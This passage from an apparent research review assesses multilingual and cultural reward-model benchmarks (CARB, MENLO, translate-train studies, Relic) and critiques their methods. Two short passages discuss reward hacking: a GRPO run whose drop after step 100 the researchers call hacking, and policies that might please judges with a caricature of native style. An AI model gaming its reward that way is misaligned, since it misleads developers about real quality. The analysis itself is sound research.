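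Uncertainty may contribute, but it leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. On Chat-Hard, surprise alone accounted for 1.4% of the variation in the Llama-based Skywork model's scores, language alone for 16.5%, and the two together for 20.5%. The pattern was reversed for BTRM on Reasoning, where surprise accounted for 21.9% and language for less than 1%. Adding language to surprise significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of classifier and category.

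The explanation also doesn't hold consistently within a language. If uncertainty makes a reward model lenient, more surprising answers should score higher within a single language, such as Hindi. For URM, they did on Safety in all 23 languages, but on Chat-Hard they scored lower in all 23.

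## Tests built on local knowledge and native speakers' judgements

A reward model can score Korean text on the same scale as English and still fail to penalize an answer that describes a Korean wedding wrongly. To test for this, researchers need prompts about particular places, along with people who know the right answers.

KUDGE, a Korean benchmark, was an early test of this kind. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that a model's skill at judging English answers predicted its skill at judging Korean ones, often better than its command of Korean did. Evaluators trained in English therefore transferred easily to Korean. But evaluators often failed to penalise factual errors, cultural misrepresentations and text in the wrong language. General skill at judging did not give them the local knowledge needed to catch mistakes about Korea.

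### How CARB is built

CARB, the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extends this kind of test to ten cultures. It labels each culture by its language, and three of the labels cover more than one country: English (the United States and Britain), Spanish (Spain and Mexico) and Arabic (Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan). The other seven are Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. None of the ten languages is low-resource.

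CARB has 8,576 sets, each with a prompt, one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model gets credit only if it ranks the right answer first, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Domain | Sets | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2,080 | Facts about customs from two collections, Cultural Atlas and MANGO |
| Values | 2,496 | Questions from the World Values Survey |
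| Safety | 2,000 | Existing datasets of toxic text in several languages |
| Linguistics | 2,000 | Idioms from language-learning websites and existing datasets |

The researchers had 24 language models write the answers. To get a right answer, they gave a strong model the prompt along with reference material about the culture in question. To get wrong answers, they gave other models material about a different culture, so a question about China might come with notes on Mexico. Software then discarded any wrong answer that happened to resemble the correct reference. (A summary table in the appendix implies that models answered the safety and linguistics prompts without this steering.)

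A reward model is less likely to score well by accident on CARB than on M-RewardBench, because CARB excludes prompts that two weak models both got right, and its right and wrong answers are about equally long. In M-RewardBench, the rejected answers tend to be longer, so a reward model's bias toward long or short answers affects its score.

### Scores by model and language

Generative reward models took seven of the top ten places. The table shows some of the leading models' scores in three of the ten languages.

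| Reward model | Type | Average | English | German | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | generative | 76.5% | 71.5% | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | generative | 75.9% | 71.5% | 85.3% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | generative | 74.7% | 66.8% | 84.5% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 73.0% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 67.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | classifier | 71.0% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 66.9% |

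The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores do not measure what the strongest judges of late 2026 can do. The generative models may also have led partly because their instructions named the culture and told them to assess each answer's cultural awareness, including its values and norms, whereas a classifier sees only the prompt and the answer.

Picking the right answer from four is harder than picking it from two, so an average of 76.5% is not directly comparable with the 90% that good judges now reach on M-RewardBench. If a judge ranked the right answer above any single wrong one 91.5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones 0.915³, or about 77%, of the time. In practice mistakes tend to cluster on difficult prompts, so the pairwise accuracy behind a 76.5% score would be between 76.5% and 91.5%.

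GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher in German than in English, but it is very unlikely to understand German better. As with MM-Eval, the questions differ between languages, and the German ones may be easier. The mix of domains differs too. Values prompts make up 39% of the sets in English, Spanish and Arabic but only 24% in the other seven languages, because the researchers sampled 192 survey questions for most languages and 384 for these three.

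That matters because values are the hardest domain for every kind of reward model. With each set counted equally, a model that got 60% on values and 80% on everything else in every language would score about 72% in English and 75% in German. English, Spanish and Arabic have the three lowest averages among the ten best models, though Vietnamese is only just above English. The researchers conclude that reward models do better in languages with more data, but the same ten models average about 74% in Thai and 72% in English. CARB can rank reward models within a language but cannot measure a gap between languages.

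Safety is the easiest domain, with most scores near 80%. The researchers think reward models do well on it because they are well trained for safety, and do poorly on values because values are subtle and subjective. But subjective questions also produce doubtful labels, so the low scores could come from errors in the reward models or in the benchmark.

In the English linguistics sets, the difference between right and wrong answers can be small. One prompt asks for the most appropriate way to turn down a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. In three of the answers, the writer thanks the colleague, declines and wishes everyone a good time. The right answer ends with the writer saying they would "love to join another time", and one of the wrong ones says "maybe I can join next time". Classifiers did better than generative models on these sets, and the researchers think that training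 on pairs makes a model more sensitive to small differences. That may be right, but most English speakers would accept either reply, so a model that rates them equally has not made a mistake about English manners.

### Predicting results after training

Developers would like to choose a reward model by its benchmark score, without training a policy with every candidate. The researchers therefore compared reward models' scores on CARB and M-RewardBench with their results in practice.

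The first test of CARB used best-of-n sampling. Four small open models each wrote 16 answers to every prompt in three tests of cultural knowledge, and 20 classifier reward models each picked the answer they scored highest. The tests were BLEnD, which covers everyday life in different countries, INCLUDE, which covers regional knowledge, and OMGEval, a set of open-ended questions. Across the 12 combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between a reward model's CARB score and the quality of its picks ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 and averaged 0.66. The published average for M-RewardBench is 0.27.

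The figure for M-RewardBench is probably too low. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* lists the reward models' best-of-n ranks twice in its appendix, once beside their CARB ranks and once beside their M-RewardBench ranks. The two lists should match, because the best-of-n ranks don't depend on which benchmark they are compared with. But for Gemma's answers on BLEnD, for example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is second of 20 in one list and twelfth in the other. If the list beside CARB is correct, M-RewardBench's average correlation is about 0.49, and CARB is still the better predictor in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but by a smaller margin. If the other list is correct, CARB's figure is wrong.

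The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The training set had 5,000 prompts each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. GPT-4o then rated the policies' answers to BLEnD and OMGEval from 1 to 10. (In a separate check, its ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.) CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in these ratings, and M-RewardBench scores for less than 10%.

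That contrast depends heavily on one reward model. It produced a good policy, but its listed accuracy on M-RewardBench is 31%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that something went wrong when the researchers ran it. The table also lists it under another row's name. The next table shows r² without that model.

| Test of the policy | CARB, 16 reward models | M-RewardBench, 16 reward models |
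|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| OMGEval | 0.66 | 0.23 |

CARB scores still clearly predict cultural knowledge after training better than M-RewardBench scores do, but M-RewardBench now has some predictive value. The highest CARB score also doesn't guarantee the best policy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest CARB score in the group, 70.3%, and its policy scored 4.81 on BLEnD, while a much smaller reward model with 61.8% on CARB produced a policy that scored 4.98.

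Some of CARB's advantage comes from its similarity to the data used to test and train the policies. BLEnD mostly tests facts about daily life, as CARB's commonsense domain does, and the MANGO collection supplied both CARB questions and some of the training prompts. The experiment supports using CARB to choose a reward model when the aim is correct answers about customs. It did not test whether the policies came closer to people's values, the domain where reward models scored lowest.

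In another run, a generative reward model, Qwen2.5-7B, supplied the reward. Both the reward and the policy's results on BLEnD rose until about step 100 of training and then fell. Unstable training is the simpler explanation, though the researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy found a way to score well without answering well. A policy that was exploiting the reward model should have kept earning high rewards.

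### Changing the fact or only the surface

A reward model might pick the right answer about China because it has learned facts about China, or because the answer mentions China and is written in Chinese. To separate these explanations, the researchers took 100 commonsense answers in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed one feature at a time.

| What changes | Example | Effect the researchers hoped for |
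|---|---|---|
| The cultural fact | Chinese people now value independence, where the original said group harmony | large |
| The label | "Chinese people" becomes "people" | small |
| The language | The Chinese answer appears in Spanish | small |
| The phrasing | The same content in different words | small |

The test covered five classifiers and five generative models. The classifier with the best CARB score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reacted most to the changed fact, as did the two best generative models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The other seven reacted more to surface changes in the text. A policy trained with one of those seven might learn to mention the user's country often, because that is easier than learning about it. To address this, the paper proposes Think-as-Locals, a method that trains a judge to write out local criteria before it decides.

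Two of the supposedly superficial changes matter to readers, which weakens the evidence for surface bias. Someone who asks a question in Chinese usually wants an answer in Chinese, so a large drop in score for a Spanish answer is often correct. Removing "Chinese" from an answer about China can also make it vaguer. The researchers concede both points but argue that a robust reward model should still be able to score an answer in another language. Rephrasing, the cleanest control, had the smallest effect.

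The measurements also have problems. For classifiers, the researchers recorded the size of each change in score but not its direction, so a model that gave the false claim about Chinese individualism a higher score would count as sensitive to culture. For generative models, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, not which answer it would choose. On CARB's four domains, these probabilities had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 with the models' prompted judgements, so they are only a rough substitute.

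In its example about China, CARB treats a generalisation about 1.4 billion people, "The Chinese value collectivism", as a fact. A reward model that lowers its score when an answer contradicts this generalisation has learned how China is usually described, which may or may not help it serve an individual user there.

### CARB's labels

In the values domain, CARB requires one right answer in every set, although the World Values Survey records a spread of opinion in each country. A reward model can therefore earn full marks only by preferring one group's answer. GPT-4o also translated the survey questions from English. They test reward models on questions chosen for an international survey, which may not be the questions about values that Thai or Jordanian users would raise.

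CARB does not contain native preference data in the strict sense, although people did check the material. Three undergraduate and graduate students, trained by two experts from a translation company, refined the prompts using web searches and machine translation. Students also reviewed 200 sets per culture, reading the source material first and relying on GPT-4's back-translations for languages they did not know. This is a sensible way to check whether an answer matches its reference, but it provides little evidence of which answer a Vietnamese speaker would prefer.

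The main text reports agreement of more than 80% among these reviewers. The appendix gives 81% for whether the wrong answers contained errors but only 72% for whether the right answers were culturally appropriate. Reviewers who could see the reference disagreed this often about the right answers, so some of the reward models' errors are probably disputable too.

The way the wrong answers were made may also leave clues. A model that receives notes on Mexico and a question about China may write an answer that mentions Mexican customs, and a reward model could reject it without any knowledge of Chinese customs. In the perturbation test, weaker reward models responded strongly to such labels, so their CARB scores may overstate their cultural knowledge. The test would be harder and more realistic if the rejected answers contained the author model's own mistakes about the right country. Qwen3-235B,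 which leads the table, was also one of the 24 models that wrote answers, so familiarity with its own style may have raised its score.

### MENLO's ratings from native speakers

Whitehouse and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built MENLO around native speakers' judgements. Its 47 language varieties include four kinds of English, Mexican and European Spanish, and Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic typed in the Latin alphabet. Unlike CARB, it includes languages with much less digital text, such as Swahili and Nepali.

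The prompts began as English templates with blanks for details such as a country or a holiday. Native speakers from each region translated them and filled the blanks with local examples. Language models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick then wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three people rated both answers from 1 to 5. This produced 6,423 pairs and 81,014 annotations. Each pair tests one of four qualities:

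- **Fluency** (1,820 pairs) is how well the text reads compared with that of an expert native speaker.
- **Tone** (1,410 pairs) covers whether an answer is helpful, engaging and fair, for example in reply to someone who has felt "stuck in neutral for weeks".
- **Localised tone** (1,815 pairs) covers local manners and expressions, such as how to ask politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering.
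- **Localised factuality** (1,378 pairs) covers facts about a place, such as how a host family prepares for a holiday and what the tasks symbolise.

In one Swedish example, a resident of Helsingborg invites the user to a food stand known for its "nattmat", or night food. One answer, which scored 5, describes simple dishes such as sausage in bread and connects them with dockers and sailors who worked late. The other, which scored 3, recommends a pizza restaurant from a web search and says that night food has no particular local significance. An English rater working from a translation might well have preferred the second answer for being specific.

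Annotators agreed closely, averaging 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. The authors had first run a pilot in five languages they speak, and could not agree reliably even among themselves about localised tone. They then rewrote the guidelines, screened annotators and divided each quality into specific points to check. Across those five languages, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84%, though it fell in Italian.

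Detailed guidelines make ratings more consistent partly by telling people what to value. One Danish prompt asks how to read tiny notes on one's wrist during an exam. The answer that refuses to help with cheating received a 2, and the one that offers tips received a 4. Annotators were rating fair tone, and the guidelines for that category tell them to look for language that does not preach. Guidelines written for a safety test might well have reversed the ratings. MENLO's native speakers judged qualities that Meta defined, whereas PRISM's participants used their own standards.

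Whitehouse and colleagues also acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better capture how its speakers talk. They spent their budget on native annotators instead, and kept the templates so that the prompts would cover similar content in every language.

### How judges compare with native speakers

Whitehouse and colleagues held out 1,766 pairs and had language models grade the answers. They counted a model as correct when its grades implied the same result as the human grades, either a win for one answer or a tie.

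Judges did much better when they graded both answers together. GPT-4.1 matched the human result 42% of the time when grading answers one by one and 59% when grading them side by side. Side-by-side grading helped all eight models tested more than adding three graded examples to the prompt did. Detailed grading criteria raised accuracy by about 2.5 points on average for single answers and by about 1 point for pairs.

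The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two open models as judges on about 4,400 of the remaining pairs. A judge earned 1 point for each exact grade, half a point for a grade that was off by one, and 1 point for getting the preference right. If native speakers gave two answers 4 and 2, a judge that gave them 4 and 3 would earn 2.5 points out of 3. When the researchers kept the half points but removed the point for the preference, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 51%, lower than before training.

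| Judge | Fluency | Tone | Localised tone | Localised factuality | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no MENLO training | 60.3% | 69.1% | 65.8% | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, no MENLO training | 55.9% | 66.8% | 60.5% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 67.7% | 67.6% | 38.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, no MENLO training | 54.0% | 68.2% | 61.4% | 38.6% | 56.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, supervised training and reinforcement learning | 66.5% | 71.1% | 65.1% | 36.7% | 61.1% |

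The best overall result was 62.6%, from Llama 4 Scout with reinforcement learning alone. Training helped with fluency and local manners but not with local facts, where even the trained judges, choosing among three possible outcomes, were right less than 40% of the time. Some answers came from models that could search the web. The judges could not, so they often had no way to check a claim about a Hebrew bus route or a Swedish food stand. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges search tools, which seems more promising than further training on the same kind of pairs.

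MENLO also says that its best judge is on a par with human annotators. That claim appears to rest on alpha, which was about 0.90 for a trained Llama 4 Scout and 0.84 among the annotators. But GPT-4.1 had an alpha of 0.86 without any training, which would put it ahead of the annotators too, although the paper says that untrained judges fall short of them. GPT-4.1 also picked the wrong result in two pairs out of five. Alpha rewards grades that are roughly right, and most answers in MENLO are fairly good, so it hardly penalises a judge for confusing a 3 with a 4, even though that confusion decides the preference in a close pair.

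A fairer comparison would set aside one annotator for each pair and measure how often that person's preference matches the others'. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether 62.6% is close to a native speaker's accuracy or far below it.

Accuracy also varied widely by language and did not follow the amount of data available. The trained Qwen3-4B was right on 82% of Turkish pairs, 41% of American English ones and 38% of Bengali ones. Each variety has only about 38 test pairs, so the 95% interval around a typical score is roughly ±16 points. Sampling error could explain most of the differences between varieties, but not the gap between Turkish and Bengali.

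When Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on MENLO's English pairs, its accuracy across all languages was 56.5%, slightly below the 57.1% it had without training. They conclude that English training is not enough for judgements this local. But the English pairs are less than a tenth of the data. Training on an equally small sample from all 47 varieties would show whether the language or the quantity of the data explains the lack of improvement.

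### Using a MENLO judge as a reward model

To see whether the judges could improve a policy, Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using the judge they had trained from the same model as the reward model. They left out localised factuality because the judge was unreliable on it. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, the judge graded them in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average grade.

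Native speakers of ten widely spoken varieties then compared answers from before and after training. A Llama 4 Scout judge that had not supplied the rewards also compared them.

| Evaluator | New policy better | New policy worse | Tie | Change in average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 55.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% | +0.36 |
| Trained Llama 4 Scout | 69.7% | 9.6% | 20.7% | +0.86 |

Native speakers preferred the new policy more often than the old one, so the training worked. But they found the new policy worse in more than a third of cases, over three times as often as the automatic judge did. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automatic judges reward a "stylistic caricature" of native writing. If a policy learned to scatter local idioms through its answers, a judge trained on grades might continue to give it high scores even as native speakers grew tired of the idioms.

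The judge that overstated the gain had been trained on thousands of native speakers' ratings. Other judges without that training estimated even larger gains across all 47 varieties, up to 1.16 points for GPT-4.1. Training on native ratings therefore seems to reduce the exaggeration but not remove it. A developer who measured progress in Thai or Tagalog with any of these judges would probably think the policy had improved about twice as much as its users thought it had.

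## Training reward models in English or in the target language

A developer who needs a Korean reward model but has no native preference data can use a reward model trained on English pairs, or train one on English pairs translated into Korean, an approach called translate-train. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options in four languages, and the English-trained reward models usually performed better. The result probably has more to do with machine translation than with the value of native data.

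### English pairs against their translations

Hong and colleagues put together about 86,000 English preference pairs from five public sources, including HelpSteer2, and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with X-ALMA, an open translation model. They trained a classifier reward model on each of the five versions, starting from two small multilingual base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. People supplied only some of the labels, because ArmoRM, an existing English reward model, had labelled 60,000 of the 108,000 pairs from which the researchers drew the training set.

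For the test, they translated RewardBench into the same four languages. The table shows average pairwise accuracy.

| Test language | Llama, trained on translations | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on translations | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
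| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English-trained models lead in every comparison, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Much of the lead comes from Reasoning, the category for code and mathematics, where the gap reaches 26.7 points in Chinese with Llama. If we average only the other three categories, the English-trained models still lead by 1.4 to 4.9 points in Spanish, Italian and Korean, but in Chinese they trail by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen.

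English-trained reward models do worst on everyday conversation in Chinese. On Chat, the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7%, not much better than guessing and 14.0 points below the Chinese-trained one. With Qwen, the gap was 11.1 points. A lack of Chinese preference data can't be the whole reason, because the Spanish-trained models had none either and still scored 61.2% and 68.7%. Another possible reason is that training on any machine-translated text prepares a reward model for a machine-translated test. The Spanish and Italian chat results are evidence against this, because the English-trained models scored higher than the target-language ones there.

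The English-trained model's overall lead nearly disappears with a larger base model. When Hong and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, the English-trained model was 0.9 points worse than the Spanish-trained one in Spanish and 0.6 to 1.1 points better than the target-language model in the other three languages. The Spanish-trained 7B model was the best of the five across the four test languages, averaging 77.0% against 76.0% for the English-trained one. This result fits poorly with the paper's description of English as the "lingua franca" of reward modelling.

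Research on reinforcement learning also suggests that English has no special status as a training language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trains policies in many languages, without preference-based reward models, and finds that English is often not the best language to transfer from. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. Transfer worked less well for lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu, where training data in the language itself helped more.

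### Signs of translation damage

All eight of the small target-language models scored higher on Reasoning in English than in the language of their own preference data, by about 10 to 34 points. For example, the Chinese-trained Llama model got 86.6% on the original English pairs but only 52.6% on the same pairs in Chinese, even though its preference data was all in Chinese.

Bad translations would explain this result. Machine translation can easily break a program, for example by translating a variable name in one line and not in the next. If X-ALMA did this to the training pairs, the target-language models learned from broken code, unlike the English-trained models. The test pairs may be broken too, since the English-trained models also lost 16 to 23 points on Reasoning outside English.

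Hong and colleagues also ran four existing reward models on their test.

| Reward model | Type | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | classifier | 90.4% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 71.5% | 69.6% |
| OffsetBias-8B | classifier | 89.4% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | generative | 86.7% | 80.4% | 78.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% |
| Self-Taught-Llama-70B | generative | 90.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 75.6% | 74.1% |

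ArmoRM's error rate more than triples between English and Chinese, from 9.6% to 30.4%. The paper calls the overall transfer strong because most scores are above 70%, but guessing would score 50%.

These drops are suspiciously large, though. GPT-4o loses 14.6 points in Chinese here. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on M-RewardBench, whose makers filtered out many bad translations. There, GPT-4o lost only 0.2 points on average across 23 languages, including two versions of Chinese. The two studies average their scores differently, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. The Chinese test items are probably faulty, and the table probably makes reward models look worse in Chinese than they are. English-trained classifiers have also improved since 2024. The newer Skywork model that Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tested beat the original baselines on M-RewardBench.

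The experiment therefore compares original English data with a machine translation of it, using test items that are also translations. The results are good evidence that translate-train is a poor choice for small reward models, but they cannot show that native preference data is unnecessary, because none of the reward models was trained on any. Native data would avoid translation errors and would also come from different prompts and judges.

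### The representation explanation

Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for why training reward models in English works better. They argue that a multilingual base model already represents many languages well and that preference training in English disturbs those representations least.

To test this, they took passages that exist in all five languages and recorded the model's internal state at the end of each version. Each state is a long list of numbers, or vector. The five vectors for one passage form a matrix with five rows, and the matrix has five singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions, largest first. The measure is the share of the largest one:

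f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

For example, suppose there are only two vectors, one for English and one for Korean, each of length 1. If they are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and f is 1/2. If they are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and f is 1. A value near 1 therefore means that the model represents all versions of the passage in nearly the same way.

Training on English data changed f least from its value in the base model. Training on Korean data raised it most, and the changes were larger in Llama than in Qwen, which fits Llama's generally larger losses from translated data. Hong and colleagues also compared the lengths of the vectors that models assign to individual tokens. These lengths were similar across languages in Llama and Qwen but differed in two models pretrained mostly on English. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama and Qwen have multilingual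 representations worth preserving.

The evidence that disturbed representations cause the losses is weak. It comes from only ten reward models, covering two base models and five training languages, and disturbance and losses are loosely related across them. Training in Korean disturbed Llama's representations most, yet English-trained reward models had a larger lead in Italian and Chinese than in Korean. More importantly, bad translations could cause both the disturbance and the losses. Garbled training text may change a model more and also make it less accurate, without the change causing the loss of accuracy.

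A high f isn't obviously bad, either. The vectors it compares come from the same passage, so f would also be 1 in an ideal model that ignored language and represented only meaning. Such a model would give a Korean answer and its English translation the same score, which many developers would want. A second measure, comparing different passages within one language, would be needed to show whether the model has also stopped distinguishing their content.

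Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could translate the English pairs into Korean and back, then train a reward model on the resulting English, translation errors included. If it did as badly as the model trained on Korean, translation would be the cause. They could also train on the Korean pairs with a penalty for moving away from the base model's representations, and see whether accuracy recovers.

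### Training a policy on the labels

Hong and colleagues then checked whether their English-trained reward models could improve a policy. They translated 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts into each target language, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. They trained the same Qwen model on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers to 805 translated prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

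The win rate rose in all four languages. The paper's introduction reports an average gain of 9.5%, and its results section reports gains of up to 11.8 percentage points. The two figures are compatible if the average is also in percentage points. Labels from the English-trained reward model worked about as well as those from the target-language model, trailing by at most 1.5 points.

The weakness on Chinese chat did not visibly carry over to the policy. The task was easier, since telling the best of four answers from the worst takes less skill than ranking a close pair. Both reward models may also have trained the policy to do something simple that GPT-4o rates highly, such as writing longer answers. A control run that always marked the longer answer as chosen would test this. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how well OpenAI's models judge other languages, and no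 native speaker compared the answers.

### Adding other languages to English data

Hong and colleagues replaced the English pairs with translations, whereas Pombal and colleagues kept their English data and added to it, which is closer to what a developer would do. Pombal and colleagues trained generative reward models, which write feedback in English about answers in other languages, and tried two kinds of additional data in French, Portuguese and Chinese.

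The first dataset was a translation of the existing English data. For the second, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new instructions in each language, then five answers to each instruction, one aimed at each quality level from 1 to 5. In every pair of answers, the one aimed at the higher level counts as chosen. This second dataset contains no judgements by native speakers, so it is not native preference data, although Pombal and colleagues call it "natively multilingual".

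The table compares results for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, the reward model picked the best of 30 answers in French, Chinese and Hindi, and another model compared those picks with the policy's ordinary answers. A score of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Training data | M-RewardBench (translated) | MM-Eval (mostly not translated) | Best-of-30 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 78.2% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
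| English and translations | 78.2% | 62.8% | 66.5% |
| English and Sonnet's examples | 76.9% | 64.8% | 68.7% |

Training on translated data lowers the MM-Eval score by 1.8 points, a loss that does not show up on a translated benchmark. Training on Sonnet's examples gives the lowest score on M-RewardBench but the highest on the other two tests. A developer who chose data by its M-RewardBench score would have rejected the data that worked best for picking answers.

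Adding even the translated data raised the best-of-30 win rate by five points over English-only data, contrary to what Hong and colleagues' results might suggest. But the English-only model had about 60,000 fewer examples, so some of the gain may come simply from having more data. The two kinds of added data are matched in size, which makes them easier to compare, but they differ in authorship as well as translation because GPT-4 wrote the English originals. On the two benchmarks, the choice of base model mattered more than the added data. With the same English data, switching from Mistral-7B to Qwen2.5-7B added 10 points on MM-Eval and 14 on M-RewardBench but left the best-of-30 win rate almost unchanged.

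### Retrieved examples for low-resource Indian languages

Transfer from English works only if the base model understands the target language, and for some languages it doesn't. In *Relic*'s example, a user asks, "Can you teach me to hotwire cars?" A Skywork classifier scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one.

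The researchers used a model built for Indian languages to translate three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, and reviewed the translations by hand. On most tests, the classifier did little better than guessing. They then tried to improve its accuracy without retraining by adding eight labelled examples from a related high-resource language, such as Hindi or Bengali, before the prompt. The table shows the Skywork model's accuracy before and after adding the examples.

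| Language | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harm) | WebGPT (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% → 64.3% | 50.3% → 62.9% | 51.7% → 57.9% |
| Santali | 43.8% → 67.9% | 61.0% → 66.3% | 45.9% → 60.3% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% → 62.8% | 59.3% → 68.3% | 48.9% → 62.5% |
| Odia | 62.5% → 77.7% | 50.1% → 67.4% | 53.2% → 65.9% |

Examples picked at random did not help much, so the method depends on a retriever, a small model that chooses them. To train it, the researchers used 1,000 answers in the target language, each labelled good or bad. For each answer, they found the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad examples in the related language, then formed all 625 good-bad pairs. The reward model scored the answer with each pair placed before it. The researchers trained the retriever to choose the pair that most raised the score of a good answer or most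 lowered the score of a bad one.

This design makes it somewhat unclear where the improvement comes from. At test time, the retriever selects examples separately for each of the two answers, without access to their labels. If it has learned to detect bad Santali answers, it can select examples that lower their scores, even if the reward model is no better at Santali than before. The two answers also have different prompts, because each is preceded by its own examples. Bradley–Terry training does not make score levels comparable across prompts, so the examples can change which answer scores higher just by shifting those levels.

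One check would be to train a simple classifier on the same 1,000 labelled answers and compare its scores with these. A developer who only wants better rankings in Santali may not need to know which component is responsible for the scores, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to improve the retriever, improve the reward model or collect more labels.

The method needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, and a small team of Santali speakers could supply a thousand. But in these experiments, the labels came with the translated English data. The gains show that the system got better at reproducing English speakers' judgments in Santali, and Santali speakers might not share those judgments. The researchers also did not test whether a policy trained with the improved scores gives better answers.

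### Training on 72 languages

Anugraha and colleagues trained generative reward models on data in 72 languages rather than adapting an English reward model. But about 95% of the 100,000 examples are in 26 high-resource languages. One of the 72 languages is Klingon, from *Star Trek*, which has a single example. Only 36% of the examples come from the two collections of human preferences, Arena-140K and HelpSteer3. About half are safety judgements, and most of the rest are exam questions with known answers.

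A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the reasoning behind each verdict, and the smaller models learned to imitate that reasoning. The table shows accuracy before and after this training. IndoPref is the closest of the three tests to native preference data. It has 4,099 human-labeled pairs based on 522 Indonesian prompts.

| Base model | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.5% → 87.6% | 80.1% → 82.6% | 68.8% → 72.2% |
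| Qwen3-14B | 88.5% → 89.2% | 84.3% → 86.1% | 73.2% → 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.2% → 85.4% | 78.0% → 81.5% | 70.0% → 68.1% |

The gains are smaller for better base models, at less than two points for Qwen3-14B. Qwen2.5-14B gained 8.2 points on the translated benchmark, M-RewardBench, but lost 1.9 on the Indonesian judgements. This is limited evidence from one model and one language, but a developer looking only at M-RewardBench would have thought the model had improved a lot for Indonesian users.

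Anugraha and colleagues attribute the gains to multilingual data, noting that their earlier R3 models, trained only on English, do worse in other languages. The new 14B model beats its R3 counterpart by 1.1 points on M-RewardBench and 1.5 on IndoPref. But the R3 models had only 4,000 or 14,000 training examples. The new 4B and 8B models also beat their R3 counterparts in English, by about two points, which suggests that the quantity or quality of the data matters as well as its languages. Training on 100,000 English examples would show how much of the gain comes from the languages.

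They also used the 14B model to label preference pairs for DPO, and compared it with NVIDIA's Nemotron-Multilingual-49B. Across 23 languages, the policy's chat win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with the 14B model's labels and to 47.0% with Nemotron's, even though the 14B model scores nearly ten points higher on MM-Eval. On INCLUDE, a set of exam questions that includes regional knowledge, the policy scored 68.8% with the 14B model's labels and 66.1% with Nemotron's.

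### The language of instructions and reasoning

Unlike a classifier, a generative reward model lets developers choose whether its instructions, its rubric (the criteria for judging) and its written reasoning are each in English or in the language of the answers. Anugraha and colleagues prepared matching versions of their training data to compare these options. The scores below are for M-RewardBench and weight its four categories equally, so they can differ slightly from those above.

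| Instructions and rubric | Reasoning | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 84.6% → 87.3% | 88.4% → 89.1% |
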